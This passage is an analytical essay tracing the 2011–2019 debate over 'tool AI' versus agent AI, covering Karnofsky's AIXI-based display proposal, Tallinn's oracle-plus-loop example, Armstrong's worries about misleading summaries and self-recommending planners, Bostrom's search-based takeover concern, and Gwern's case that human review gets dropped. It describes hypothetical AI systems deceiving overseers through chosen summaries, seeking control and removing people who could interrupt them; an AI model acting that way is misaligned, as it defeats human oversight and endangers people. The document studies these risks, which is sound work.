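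Yudkowsky added that such specialists would also have to understand exactly what people gain when a plan has to go through a human being. He had thought about this a good deal but admitted that he hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely. Whether a tool is safer depends almost entirely on that gain. He gives good reasons to doubt that it is large, but no way to estimate it.

He also disputed Karnofsky's estimate that even a carefully checked Friendly AGI would bring catastrophe more than 90% of the time. He asked what Karnofsky knew that 100 expert checkers would all miss. He argued that human values are complicated but finite. If humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for a wrong guess, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome", though he expected neither condition to hold. If 90% was too high, the agent was less dangerous than Karnofsky thought, and the tool's safety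 advantage over it was smaller.

### Karnofsky's answer: a display that doesn't choose its words

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more exact design based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward across all those programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough to argue about.

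Yudkowsky had named Hutter as a rare designer who realized, after talking with SI, that his own creation would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. When a reader asked Hutter about this, he denied ever saying it. Another reader then quoted a passage on the same issue from Hutter's book.

Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation to AIXI. In his proposal, the programmers would write software that

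1. computes the best policy by AIXI's formula,
2. prints the policy in readable form,
3. answers questions about what the policy would affect, and
4. contains no code for carrying the policy out.

If the policy looked destructive, they would adjust the goal and run the program again. If it looked safe, they would carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many successful rounds.

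The program prints plans and answers questions using fixed procedures that don't maximize a utility function, which deals with the patient's case fairly well. A badly stated goal might still make the patient's death the top-scoring plan, but the program would print it as a proposal, which he could refuse, and nothing in its design would lead it to present the plan as a prognosis. Some later designs for predictors aim at something similar by never rewarding the system for the effects of its answers.

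Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain an AI's plans to people. The programs inside AIXI predict only its next input, and they might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or anything else. The resulting policy is a string of raw output signals, which no simple printout could turn into "drain the wetlands". He thought somebody might develop a planner whose reasoning people could read, but that this would at least be hard.

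He also saw a problem with the questions, since every plan has a vast number of effects and a report has to select the ones that matter. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know that people value music might not mention the loss. To select the right effects, it would need much of the knowledge of human values that a Friendly AI needs. This is a limit on tools, but it doesn't favour agents, because an agent with the same gap in its knowledge would also destroy the collection, without giving anyone a chance to ask about it first.

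Karnofsky answered that software developers had solved such problems repeatedly. Google Maps doesn't think the way a driver does, yet it makes good predictions and shows the reasons for them on a map. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was nowhere near as complex as a human brain. He gave the example of the system that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for recommending films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he suggested trying to find out why it had picked a film. He planned to keep parts of an AI understandable to its programmers, and he expected this to be "possibly 30% of total headache". Karnofsky guessed that the winning team had good ways of seeing why its system recommended what it did, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

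In his closing comment on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to settle the disagreement. He still thought tools were likely to be safer and quicker to develop. If so, safety would depend largely on the developers' competence and care, and it was unclear what an outside team of Friendliness specialists would add. He rejected the claim that "tool AI" was incoherent, but admitted that he had had limited success defining it formally.

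### Readers who had smaller tools in mind

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had attacked one dangerous subset of tools and then dismissed the rest. One of them, commenting on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, took "tool AI" to mean decision support, such as a program that plans routes or decides where products go on a shop's shelves. People can test such a program in trial runs. "There are no dark secrets lurking in the soul of A*," the reader wrote. The reader thought corporate strategy would have to wait until AI had developed enough for people to trust it with the task.

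This defends narrow tools well, but it gives up much of what Karnofsky had proposed, because he and Tallinn had been discussing a tool better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. The same reader also saw that a narrow tool can become hard to supervise once everybody uses it. A program that recommends careers to one schoolchild seems harmless, but if every schoolchild uses it, it has to decide which of them to steer toward medicine, and no child can see how it is dividing them up.

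Another reader suggested removing the reward for manipulation by replacing the real user in the planner's model of the world with an imaginary one who always does what the program recommends. Since plain instructions would always work on this imaginary user, the program would gain nothing from trickery. Yudkowsky called the suggestion ingenious in a certain sense, then asked how the program would report its instructions and the reasons for them, and whether anyone would check for differences between the imaginary consequences and the real ones. Someone else remarked that the easiest way for such a program to make a user happy would be to print "be happy". A reader replied that giving useless advice was at least a better way to fail than wiping out all life.

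### Armstrong on plans that people know only from a summary

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that the tool was superintelligent. He expected that, if asked to prevent suffering, it would produce a long list of ways to kill or lobotomise everyone, perhaps with no good plan among them. The list would still be useful, because the programmers could correct the goal and try again.

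He worried more that a real plan would consist of instructions to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain politician an email, with no "kill everyone" label. People could choose between such plans only by reading the tool's summaries, so he thought the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

If the programmers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, the tool could describe a plan to lobotomise everyone as a plan to cure everyone, provided the victims later agreed with that description. The programmers can't fix this by comparing sample summaries and picking the better ones, because they don't know what the tool is summarising. They can train the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considered better than nothing but weak.

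He did find one clear difference in the tool's favour. An agent could carry out a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude and so on, whereas people following the same plan on a tool's advice would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop. But he argued that a tool looking for plans that work would reject any that people would interrupt, and favour those they wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. He concluded that a tool seemed "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much".

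Commenters objected that *Tools versus agents* assumed a machine nobody could inspect. One also argued that a tool only reports which plans score highest and has no goal that depends on what people do with the list. This is a fair reading of Karnofsky's definition, but the argument holds only if the tool scores each plan as though people had already adopted it. If the score includes the chance that people will accept the plan and carry it out, persuasive plans rise to the top of the list whether or not the tool has any lasting goal.

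### How much of the advantage is left

Suppose an agent would carry out a catastrophic plan with probability *a*. A tool using the same planner shows the plan to people first, and they catch a catastrophic one with probability *c*. Let *m* be any extra risk that comes from choosing reports for their effect on the reader. The tool's risk is then roughly *a*(1 − *c*) + *m*. With invented numbers and an agent's risk of 10%, the results look like this:

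| What the tool provides | *c* | *m* | Tool's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer people can test safely | 95% | 0 | 0.5% |
| A plan people can partly follow | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| A plan people know only from a summary | 20% | 0 | 8% |
| The same, with reports chosen for their effect on the reader | 20% | 5% | 13% |

Yudkowsky and Armstrong made a good case that *c* falls as plans become harder to understand, and that some obvious ways of improving the explanations make *m* greater than zero. This shrinks the tool's advantage but doesn't generally remove it. The tool is more dangerous than the agent only if *m* is greater than *a* × *c*. With an agent's risk of 10%, *m* would have to exceed 9.5% if people catch 95% of catastrophic plans, but only 2% if they catch 20%. According to a commenter on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Bostrom suggested another exception, in which an agent with safe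 goals might respond better to an unexpected event than a tool whose behaviour nobody could predict.

The advantage remains large where people can check the answer, which can be easy even if finding it was very hard. The Rubik's Cube took decades of research, but anyone can confirm a 20-move solution by making the turns. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a system that tries to prove or disprove a mathematical statement from given axioms and returns to its original state after each problem. It would know almost nothing about the outside world, and a simple program could check its proofs. Another commenter replied that such a system would become really useful only once people gave it knowledge of physics, and that with enough knowledge of the Earth and of human beings it could become dangerous.

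Karnofsky most wanted a tool's help with the theory of Friendliness, which is harder to check than a proof. Researchers using a tool to test a utility function would reject a plan that openly called for killing everyone, but they might not recognise the same plan if it were presented as a list of laboratories to fund and emails to send.

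## The argument that others will build agents anyway, 2011–2013

Even if a tool is much safer than an agent, as Karnofsky argued, building tools makes the world safer only if it makes agents less likely or less harmful. Several people on SI's side thought it would do neither. They expected the tool's owner to turn it into an agent, or somebody else to build one, and they thought a group that kept to tools out of caution could do nothing about it. This argument from other builders is about the policy of building only tools, so a person can accept it and still think that tools are the safer design.

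### Tallinn's "master program"

Tallinn made an early version of the argument by email on 13 May 2011, three days after his phone call with Karnofsky. He considered an oracle that was able to improve its own code but refrained from doing so. He thought this arrangement was unstable, because somebody could connect the oracle to a "trivial 'master' program", either on purpose or through a bug. His example in Karnofsky and Tallinn was a program that keeps asking the oracle which data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. It needs only a few lines:

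```
repeat:
    PACKET = ask the oracle what to send next to reach GOAL
    send PACKET to the internet
```

The oracle and the loop together form an agent because they choose actions toward a goal and carry them out, even though the oracle only answers questions and the loop only passes the answers on. Two days later, Tallinn added that the goal could be a better oracle. The master program would then ask for improvements to the oracle's code and install them, starting the self-improvement that the oracle itself had never attempted.

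Karnofsky answered that adding such a loop would "probably though not definitely" turn his Google Maps AGI into an agent. He suggested that a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. But he thought the usual reply was probably correct, that a machine cleverer than humans would work out how to overpower them, just as humans worked out how to kill elephants.

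He would have had trouble denying this, since his case for tools was that programmers can separate calculating a plan from carrying it out. If the step of carrying out the plan is that easy to separate, anyone with access to the program can add it back.

Tallinn also explained why owners would want to. He imagined several groups with competing machines of this kind, each under "enormous strategic pressure" to make its own the most powerful. A group could improve its machine's predictions, sabotage its rivals, or reduce the time the machine spent waiting for a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine finds the next step of a plan in one minute and its owner takes nine minutes to read and approve it. Together they complete six steps an hour, while the machine would complete sixty without the review.

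Karnofsky agreed that the pressure existed but didn't think it was very relevant. He expected that whoever first switched on such a machine could quickly use it to develop superweapons and take control of the world, including anyone else building an AGI. In his view, that person "probably wins, with or without self-modification". Several machines might exist at once, but he thought it very unlikely that reckless and unethical people would be running all of them.

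This reply offers little reassurance about tools. It also rules out a race only by assuming that one group would win almost immediately. If several groups had machines of similar ability and none could win within a few weeks, each would have the incentive Tallinn described to stop reviewing its machine's plans.

### The "race for power"

By May 2012 several people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents to gain power and outrun other teams. Karnofsky answered in his essay that even if this was true, it didn't support SI's plan. He argued that everybody knows it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before its owner is very sure that it will help, and that a programmer who launches an agent to gain power is already ignoring this danger. He saw no reason to expect such a programmer to use Friendliness theory, because it would slow the project down just as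 ordinary testing would. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, although he didn't describe any.

He had tried this answer on Tallinn a year earlier, imagining himself as the programmer. He wrote that if he owned such a machine and were greedy, he would immediately set about taking control of the world. The last thing he would want was to let the machine modify itself beyond recognition and act on its own, especially if he had read SI's warnings. He wouldn't trust Friendliness research either, however thoroughly someone had checked it. The greedy owner he described in 2011 keeps his machine as a tool and the greedy programmer he described in 2012 launches an agent, but neither has any use for SI's theory.

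### Six careful teams and a seventh

Muehlhauser gave the shortest version of the argument in July 2012, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He argued that people have incentives to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, he wrote, "the 7th team could still build Agent AI and destroy the world".

Muehlhauser aimed this argument at what he called a common mistake, the belief that everyone will be fine if "we" just build tools. He said Karnofsky hadn't made this mistake. Karnofsky had suggested using tools to improve the chances of building a safe agent, and Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AI team might well do so if it could find a safe way.

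If one team gives up building agents, the chance that someone builds one may fall only a little, while a fairly weak measure that reaches every team can lower it much more. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven teams independently has a 10% chance of building an agent. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If one team gives up agents for good, the chance falls to 47%. If something instead makes all seven teams half as likely to build one, it falls to 30%.

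Readers developed the argument in the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. One, who claimed no professional expertise, had never understood SI to be against tools. This reader took SI's point to be that nobody could stop everyone else from building a self-modifying AGI. Any programmer with the skills who became convinced that such an AGI would reach his goals faster, or with fewer resources, would build it "whether you think it's a good idea or not". SI's choice of which approach to recommend would therefore make no practical difference. The reader compared this to a country that would prefer to settle disputes with remote-controlled battle robots, when somebody else may still decide that a giant bomb is quicker and cheaper. Without a Friendly AI already in place, the reader argued, people would be "effectively defenseless".

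A second reader argued that as research on narrow AI for tools accumulates, it becomes easier to build a general agent, and expected that some people like Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, would be "crazy enough to try it". The reader thought that Kaj Sotala, who also wrote about the risks of AI, had made a similar point. If the reader is right, careful people who build tools make it easier for the people they are worried about to build agents.

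### Four premises and two conclusions

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent gives its owner more than a tool does.
2. Research on tools shortens the path to a general agent.
3. Many groups are able to follow that path.
4. A safety organisation cannot bind them.

People have drawn two conclusions from these premises. The first is that a tool-only policy among careful developers does not stop others from building agents. The second is that a safety organisation should therefore build a safe agent first.

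The first premise is plausible wherever speed matters. In 2012 one reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that automated programs already did all the fastest share trading, while people with advisory software still dominated trading at slower speeds. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later made the economic case for agents.

SI's side asserted the second premise more than they argued for it. Whether it holds depends on the tool, since a better route planner would probably help a general agent little, while a better general method of prediction could help a great deal. Muehlhauser gave a reason to take the premise seriously in October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Amodei and another machine-learning researcher to discuss the plans of MIRI, as SI was by then called. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records him as saying that the easiest and fastest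 route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". If so, developers of narrow tools were also building components for AGI.

The third premise was a forecast that the number of capable groups would grow as computers got cheaper and methods spread. It did not describe 2012 well. Yudkowsky could name only a few people then working on serious, self-described AGI research programs. One was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which had several million dollars of venture capital. None of those he named thought that tool AI was the obvious answer to the safety problem.

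The fourth premise is true if "bind" means compel, but an organisation may also persuade. One reader of *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* argued that building a movement was already progress for SI, because much of its mission was to talk people out of doing something very dangerous. Another saw no evidence that anyone who had been likely to build an AI soon had decided not to. A third cited Muehlhauser's report that Moshe Looks, who worked on AGI at Google, had become quite safety-conscious and supported SI. A fourth thought SI was more likely to influence young people who would otherwise have gone into AGI research, but couldn't name any.

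Conclusion 1 follows from the first, third and fourth premises if it means only that agents remain likely. The second premise further weakens the case for tools, because it suggests that careful work might fail to prevent an agent and also make one more likely.

### Why the second conclusion doesn't follow

Conclusion 2 depends on several assumptions that are not among the four premises. The organisation must be able to finish a safe agent before anyone finishes an unsafe one. That agent must be able and willing to stop the others. The risk that it goes wrong must be lower than the risk of leaving it unbuilt, and no other course of action can be better.

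Some of the argument's premises even count against it. The more groups that can build an agent, the less likely any one of them is to be first. If seven teams are equally fast, each has a one-in-seven chance, and a team that stops to prove its design safe is probably slower than the rest. Also, if research on tools shortens everyone's path to an agent, research on an agent should shorten it more, unless the team keeps its work secret. SI's staff had seen this problem in 2011, when they worried about publishing anything useful for building AGI.

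A commenter on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* argued that SI's mission makes sense if the best way to prevent a badly built AGI is to build a Friendly one whose goals include preventing it. Finding the best way means weighing how effective a Friendly AI would be at prevention against how dangerous it would be itself, and doing the same for every alternative. On this reading, Karnofsky thought tools were the better option. Anyone who disagreed had to show either that a Friendly AI was less dangerous than he believed or that tools were less effective. The commenter thought the second was more plausible.

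The argument that others will build agents anyway is probably right, but it isn't enough to support the Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly agent. Tools are a poor defence if they do nothing to stop other builders, but a supposedly Friendly agent may be a worse one. Karnofsky put the chance that such an agent would lead to catastrophe at more than 90%. If the risk is that high, an organisation would do better to build nothing and work on security, so the Institute also had to dispute his estimate.

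Muehlhauser didn't commit SI to conclusion 2. He replied to Karnofsky that a self-improving agent was only one of the approaches SI was considering, and that working out which was best required the kind of experts SI wanted to hire. Karnofsky saw a drawback in leaving the approach open. He distinguished an organisation that builds a Friendly AGI, one that develops a theory for other teams to use, and one that does whatever reduces the risk. He argued that a broader mission makes it harder for donors to tell whether the work is succeeding, and requires the organisation to be more impressive in general.

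### Would a reckless builder use a safety method?

In his reply about the race for power, Karnofsky assumes that the dangerous builder knows he is being reckless. A reader of his essay objected that such builders might wrongly believe they had a working theory of Friendliness. The reader argued that if SI already had code that anyone could add to an AGI, these builders would use it.

Whether a programmer in a race would use the method depends largely on how long it takes to apply. He may refuse one that takes three years, but he might use one that takes an afternoon, even if he cared about nobody else, since he presumably wants to survive. So Karnofsky's reply works against a theory that is slow to apply, but much less well against a finished product.

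Yudkowsky, however, doubted that such a product was possible. In October 2013 he said he had never had much hope of going to some random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and showing it how to make its AI safe. The project would have needed to work with great care from the beginning. A Friendly AI might be able to use pieces of somebody else's system, but he didn't think anyone could add Friendliness to the whole system afterward. This helps Karnofsky's case, because it means SI's results wouldn't reach the people most likely to cause a catastrophe.

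Others at the meeting were less pessimistic. The other machine-learning researcher thought that the more technical work on safety was done beforehand, the later in a project developers could add safety. Building it in from the start would require the least technical work, but somebody would have to persuade the developers much earlier. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might sell in ten or twenty years, made with statistical methods that nobody fully understood. He doubted that an AI with such a part would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put a well-understood learning algorithm of that kind into a Friendly AI, but he was much more nervous about any part that set the system's policies for changing itself.

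### Stopping or slowing the others

If a safety theory won't reach reckless builders, somebody has to stop them or at least slow them down. A reader complained that Muehlhauser had equated managing AI risk with building a Friendly AI, although many people believe governments can ban dangerous research.

Muehlhauser replied that AI would be much harder to ban than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires rare material and heavy equipment, which inspectors can track to some degree, whereas AI research requires only "a few computers". Monitoring every computer in the world would still require recognising dangerous code, which is difficult before anyone has written it. He added that the financial, military and political rewards for building AGI were huge. He said the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel therefore favoured a "Nanny AI" to watch over everyone else, but Muehlhauser thought it might be as hard to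 build as a Friendly AI.

This was a reasonable view of AI research in 2012. It fits the most capable systems of the 2020s less well, because their developers train them in large data centres full of specialised chips. MIRI itself later supported a ban.

A second reader suggested restricting computing in general, before machines became powerful enough for AGI. Someone in the thread replied that existing computers were probably already powerful enough, but that slower progress in hardware should still delay AGI, because programmers with less computing power need better ideas. Stopping progress altogether looked very hard, since any country that slowed down would soon fall behind the others. Another reader thought this could work without a world government, arguing that chip factories are so expensive to protect that an alliance the size of NATO might be enough.

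Delaying reckless agents can be worth a lot even if it doesn't stop them permanently. Suppose a reckless agent has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and researchers need 20 years to learn how to build a safe one. The chance that they get their 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Halving the yearly chance raises this to 60%, but that helps only if someone uses the time to work on building a safe agent.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether it slows software or hardware. Muehlhauser warned of a "computing overhang", in which the hardware for AGI exists long before the software. Once somebody develops the software, the world could go from one autonomous AI to ten billion as fast as people can copy a program. Slowing software research while computers keep improving could therefore make the eventual change more sudden, whereas slowing hardware would not.

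Readers also argued about whether people always build what they can. One compared Karnofsky to somebody who, before the atomic bomb, would have asked scientists to agree to work on something less destructive. This reader wrote that once the human mind becomes aware of such a possibility, it never rests until it has achieved it. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a bomb that could crack the planet or a cobalt bomb, which is a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting fallout.

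The second reader conceded that these would need massive infrastructure and political will, while building an agent might require only information once computers were powerful enough. The first replied that nobody could gain anything from cracking the planet, whereas AI seemed to offer answers to questions people had always asked. The examples refute the general claim that people build everything they can, but because of these differences, they provide little evidence about whether people would refrain from building something as profitable as AI.

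### Could narrow AI prevent AGI?

Tools might also delay or prevent general agents by making some group powerful enough to stop everyone else from building them. In June 2011 Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether teams of people equipped with narrow AI might delay or block "true" AGI, for example by making an all-controlling world government possible. Tallinn put the probability that narrow AI would prevent AGI at "nontrivial but significantly below 50%". He thought narrow AI would become much more powerful but would leave its owners open to attack in areas it didn't cover.

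Karnofsky predicted that narrow AI would probably make SI's work obsolete before AGI arrived. This doesn't contradict the estimate, because a team with such AI might only do SI's research better and faster. The two men could therefore have agreed that tools would probably make SI's work obsolete but probably wouldn't stop agents.

By Tallinn's estimate, tools could still do considerable good. Even a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe would be large compared with what most organisations can hope to achieve. But the estimate doesn't include the serious dangers that could come from a world government that blocks AGI.

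### Could SI finish first?

The plan to build a safe agent also required a team, which SI didn't have. Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough sympathetic people to find exceptional mathematicians among them. Until shortly before then, SI had lacked the money and public interest to start forming a team, so it had mostly been building a movement.

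By the October 2013 meeting, MIRI had turned to technical research. Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". According to Open Philanthropy, he added that the AI didn't have to come from MIRI, but it did have to come from a project far more concerned with safety than any AI project was then. Karnofsky later asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own Friendly AI or produce research that anyone could use.

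Muehlhauser's remark about the fastest route to AGI is a problem for this plan. He compared a Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose designers choose a structure that lets them guarantee how it will behave. People who want something that works with minimal design effort choose a very different structure. If the quickest route was a mass of machine learning and narrow programs, a team that insisted on guarantees was taking a slower one. To finish first, it needed a head start, much better people, or rivals who had more trouble than expected. It might also hope that somebody would slow its rivals down, but then it was already relying on limits.

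### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that without any cautious work, there is a 70% chance that somebody builds a reckless agent, and that 90% of such agents lead to catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

A cautious group can try to improve on this in three ways. It can build tools, in which case its research raises the probability that others build an agent to 0.9. The tools carry a 5% risk of catastrophe themselves but avert 30% of the catastrophes that remain. It can race to build a safe agent, and this research also raises the others' probability to 0.9. If the group wins, its agent fails catastrophically 30% of the time and otherwise stops everyone else. Or it can build tools while governments limit other builders, which cuts the probability that others build an agent to 0.5.

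| What the cautious group does | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 × 0.9 | 63% |
| Builds tools | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 59% |
| Races, with a 20% chance of winning | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 71% |
| Races, with a 60% chance of winning | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 50% |
| Builds tools, with limits on others | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 35% |

In this example, conclusion 1 is true because agents become more likely when the group builds tools. But building tools is still slightly better than doing nothing, since the tools prevent some of the harm. Whether conclusion 2 is true depends on the chance of winning. Racing is better than doing nothing if that chance is above 35%, and better than building tools if it is above about 43%.

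A better chance of winning lowers the total risk only if the group's own agent is reasonably safe, as it would be with a 30% failure rate. With Karnofsky's 90%, a better chance raises the total risk, because the group's agent is as dangerous as a reckless one and the group is more certain to build it than others are. The total risk would be 83% with a 20% chance of winning and 86% with a 60% chance.

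The total risk from building tools depends mostly on how much they help other builders and how much harm they avert. If they averted nothing, the total risk would be 82%, much worse than doing nothing. They would have to avert about a quarter of the remaining catastrophes to match the risk of doing nothing. If they averted 30% but gave other builders no help, the risk would be 47%. The tools' own 5% risk matters less, since doubling it would raise the total only from 59% to 61%.

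Limits on other builders make the biggest difference, and they don't have to be very strict. Once they reduce the probability that others build an agent to about 0.76, building tools carries the same total risk as entering a race that the group has a 60% chance of winning. Even without tools, limits that cut that probability to 0.5 would bring the total risk down to 45%. But the example assumes that somebody can impose such limits, which Muehlhauser thought practically impossible in 2012.

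## Why tools were expected to be turned into agents, 2014–2019

People who argue that others will build agents anyway assume that an agent is more useful to its owner than a tool. In 2012 SI's side mostly asserted this, but from 2014 on several writers tried to explain it. They suggested that a good enough planner would recommend putting itself in charge, that a powerful search might start to behave like an agent, that requiring human approval is too burdensome, and that a system learns better if it can act.

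### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong's short July 2014 post *Tools want to become agents* begins with the list of plans that a tool AI would produce for its owner. Each plan has to work with the owner's resources, such as money, energy and political influence, and the best plans use them most effectively. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the owner's staff. Armstrong therefore argued that, for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

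In the earlier example, the health minister's program ranked draining the wetlands first, with 400 predicted deaths from malaria. The list could also include a plan in which the program runs the whole campaign and changes it every week as reports come in. If the program predicted 250 deaths under that plan, it would rank the plan first even without any desire to be in charge, because it ranks plans only by predicted deaths.

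The minister can still refuse, but Armstrong pointed out that the plan might not mention the change openly. It could be a complicated project that copies the software into an agent as a side effect, or it could leave the ministry consulting the program so often that the program is effectively in control. He had raised the second possibility in 2012 in *Tools versus agents*, where he wrote that almost any plan works better if a very capable AI oversees it, so plans that bring people back for more advice will rank higher.

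Armstrong's argument holds only if the program can consider plans in which it plays a part and estimate how well it would do. Karnofsky's program went through a fixed list of actions, so it could recommend itself only if somebody had put that option on the list. Google Maps compares only routes, so it can't recommend that it drive the car. The argument does apply to a planner that can make its own plans from anything its owner can do, which is what people would want for open-ended problems.

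One commenter thought a machine's crucial ability was modelling changes to itself, and imagined one with two modules that has to solve a problem as cheaply as possible. It uses eBay to sell the module it doesn't need, although its owner will need that module tomorrow. Another commenter argued that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that keeps going. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that makes it an agent. That is true, but somebody still has to adopt the plan. He also conceded that he had only a toy example, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

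A third commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This could happen even with a planner that doesn't know about itself, as long as its owners find each added bit of autonomy convenient.

### Bostrom on powerful searches

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered whether ordinary software might take over so many tasks that nobody would need a general intelligence. He answered, in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, that a modern economy has far too many kinds of task for people to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the programmers had finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore be very valuable, and one of the most valuable tasks to automate would be writing software. He thought that learning,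 reasoning and planning across so many fields would amount to general intelligence.

He then looked at how such software would find its answers. As AI improves, a programmer can leave more of the work to the machine. In the extreme case, the programmer only writes down what counts as success, and the machine searches for something that meets that definition. The result might meet it and still be disastrous, like a plan to end suffering by killing everyone. A person reading the machine's report has some chance of catching that.

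Bostrom's other worry was that the software might cause a catastrophe before it reported any answer. A sophisticated search has to plan its own work, including which possibilities to explore, what data to collect and how to use the available computers. If the search is powerful enough, its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. The catastrophe would happen if the software carried out that plan.

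This argument develops Tallinn's 2011 question about what a predictor might do to improve its estimate. It also depends on the search being able to affect something outside its own calculation. A chess program may examine billions of positions, but it cannot order another server. The danger grows as owners give the search money, internet access or control over other machines to handle a wider range of problems.

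A member of an online reading group on the book argued that the danger was limited to searches that people can't inspect. He said he could pause an ordinary constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and predict exactly what it would do next. He was less sure about neural networks, which weakens his argument because the most capable AI systems now use them. A later comment in the same discussion cited research on "mesa-optimisation", in which the training process is the search and the result is itself an agent, perhaps with different goals from the ones its designers trained for.

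Bostrom concluded that the apparent safety of tools might be an illusion. He thought that if a tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent could develop agent-like behaviour by accident, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that its programmers could more easily see what criteria determined its output. Seeing the criteria helps only if the programmers can write good ones, and Karnofsky had doubted that they could. Bostrom also gave some support to the claim that tools shorten the path to agents. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he thought anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI.

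### What approval costs

The reading group also discussed a simpler reason to expect agents. A tool keeps a person involved in everything it helps to achieve, so if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate the decisions too. One reader doubted that people would be slower or scarcer than AI. He expected them to stay faster at some tasks, and he thought early human-level systems might each need a supercomputer, which would make machines scarcer than people. This is a good objection as long as an hour of the machine costs more than an hour of the person checking it.

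The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the economic case at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in 2016 and later extended. He based it on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process becomes when only part of it is sped up. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed.

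Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each needing one second of computation, and a person earning $30 an hour takes a minute to review each step.

| | No review | Review of 1% of steps | Review of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 17 minutes | 27 minutes | 16.9 hours |
| Total time with a computer ten times faster | 1.7 minutes | 12 minutes | 16.7 hours |
| Reviewer's pay | $0 | $5 | $500 |
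| Best chance of catching a single harmful step, if the reviewer picks steps at random | 0% | 1% | 100% |

Reviewing every step makes the task take 61 times as long, and the review accounts for 98% of that time. A computer ten times faster would therefore save an owner who insists on full review only about 15 minutes out of nearly 17 hours, while it would cut the time by 90% for a competitor who skips review. Hiring 60 reviewers would shorten the review if the steps didn't depend on each other, but it would still cost $500.

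Reviewing 1% of the steps adds only ten minutes and $5, but the system carries out the other 990 steps without approval, so it is already an agent most of the time. How safe this is depends on which steps the person reviews. Ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding a fault that affects 100 of the steps, but only a 1% chance of finding a fatal fault in a single step. If someone can tell beforehand which ten steps are dangerous, such as payments and deletions, reviewing those could catch nearly all of the danger in the same ten minutes. Karnofsky's proposal to drop review only for kinds of request that had proved safe was a version of this.

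Gwern also argued that human involvement eventually makes results worse. In "advanced chess", people play alongside chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, human players mainly chose between moves that the program suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. He thought drivers who follow GPS directions were losing their skills in a similar way, and that work pressure was leading overseers of American military drones to approve decisions without properly checking them.

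Chess is a favourable case for him because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A person checking a chess program's moves can help only by finding better ones, but someone checking the malaria plan can also notice that three villages would lose their fishing, which nobody had accounted for in the goal. Even a program far better than people at finding plans may still need them to notice such omissions.

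Competition can change a tool even if the tool never acts by itself. YouTube used to recommend the videos it predicted a viewer would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, so that the system accounts for how a recommendation affects what people watch later. The lead researcher described this in 2019 as the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years", because it could "lead the users toward a different state". The system still only suggests videos, but it now chooses them for their effect on the viewer, which is what Yudkowsky had feared from an AI that explains its plans.

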